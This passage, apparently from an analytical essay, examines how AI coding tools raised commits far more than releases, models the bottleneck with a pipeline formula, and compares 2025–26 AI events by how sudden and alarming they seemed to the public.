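Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by as much as 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The comparison is slightly unfair because the release figure leaves out agents working alone, which could not publish releases. Without those agents, commits still rose by about 140%.

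People may adopt a new tool just before a busy period, which would exaggerate its effect. The researchers checked for this with two products unrelated to AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, but commits rose 23% after people adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software. Even if timing explained that whole increase, most of the gain from AI would remain.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which every stage needs both the output of the stage before and some human effort. In a standard form, with the values that best fit code completion, the model is

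y = (0.75x⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

where x is how many times the output of one stage has grown, and y is how many times the output of the next stage grows if people work no harder. Code completion made the number of lines 3.28 times as large. Applying the formula five times in a row gives 1.54 times as many files, then 1.30, 1.19 and 1.13 for the stages in between, and finally 1.09 times as many releases, close to the measured 1.10. Even if the amount of code became infinite, the next stage could grow by only 59%. Agents do better than the formula predicts because they also take over some of the later work, and the researchers think the gap may narrow as this continues.

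App store data show the same pattern among users. About 100,000 new iPhone apps appeared in April 2026, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 a month before the spring of 2025. But the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not increase, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Either many of the new apps were poor or people had not found them yet.

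If this explanation is right, people become alarmed when AI affects their own lives, however quickly or slowly the tools improve. Someone whose phone works as it did in 2021 has had no gradual changes to get used to. The truck driver in the Associated Press poll who feared self-driving trucks is consistent with this. But the explanation doesn't fit the 2023 polls, in which most American voters already wanted AI to slow down before coding agents had changed much. It also explains little about the laboratories. A laboratory's product is its next model, and by METR's estimate Anthropic's models really were improving about twice as fast.

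The study also supports programmers' reports of a jump in the winter of 2025–26. Among people who took up Claude Code in its first three weeks, the effect on commits levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. The data end only about a month later, but they record what programmers did rather than what they remembered. If the data are right, AI's abilities improved abruptly in public and no general alarm followed.

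### Four cases compared

The same event can be gradual for one group and sudden for another, so the second column separates the change from the news of it.

| Case | Gradual or sudden? | Alarming? | Explanations it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's rising share of code, 2025–26 | Gradual but fast inside Anthropic; sudden for outsiders, who got the main figures in June 2026 | Not very | Gradualness for insiders; for outsiders, secrecy before June, then distrust of the company and the view that nothing had been crossed |
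| OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.3-Codex helped create itself, February 2026 | Sudden | Not very | Understanding makes AI dull; distrust; nothing had been crossed |
| The security incidents, from July 2026 | Sudden | Yes | Gradualness, secrecy, and the view that people react to visible effects; counts against the view that understanding always makes AI dull |
| METR's assessment, November 2026 | Gradual change, sudden news | Yes, among specialists | Secrecy and distrust of companies |

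The GPT-5.3-Codex statement is the strongest evidence that gradualness was not the whole cause. On a single day, a leading company announced something very like what people had feared since Good, the press repeated it within hours, and few people were alarmed. Earlier claims about AlphaEvolve and GPT-5 may have prepared readers, so that the announcements themselves came in steps, but there had been only a handful of them in nine months, and most people had probably not heard the earlier ones. A simpler explanation is that fixing bugs and adjusting servers did not look like the start of anything significant.

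The security incidents fit the gradualness explanation, since they were sudden and frightened people. But they don't favour it over most rival explanations. The attack on Hugging Face also had a victim, became public through an embarrassing admission, and revealed something OpenAI had known before the public did. Any of these could have caused the alarm even if the attack hadn't been sudden.
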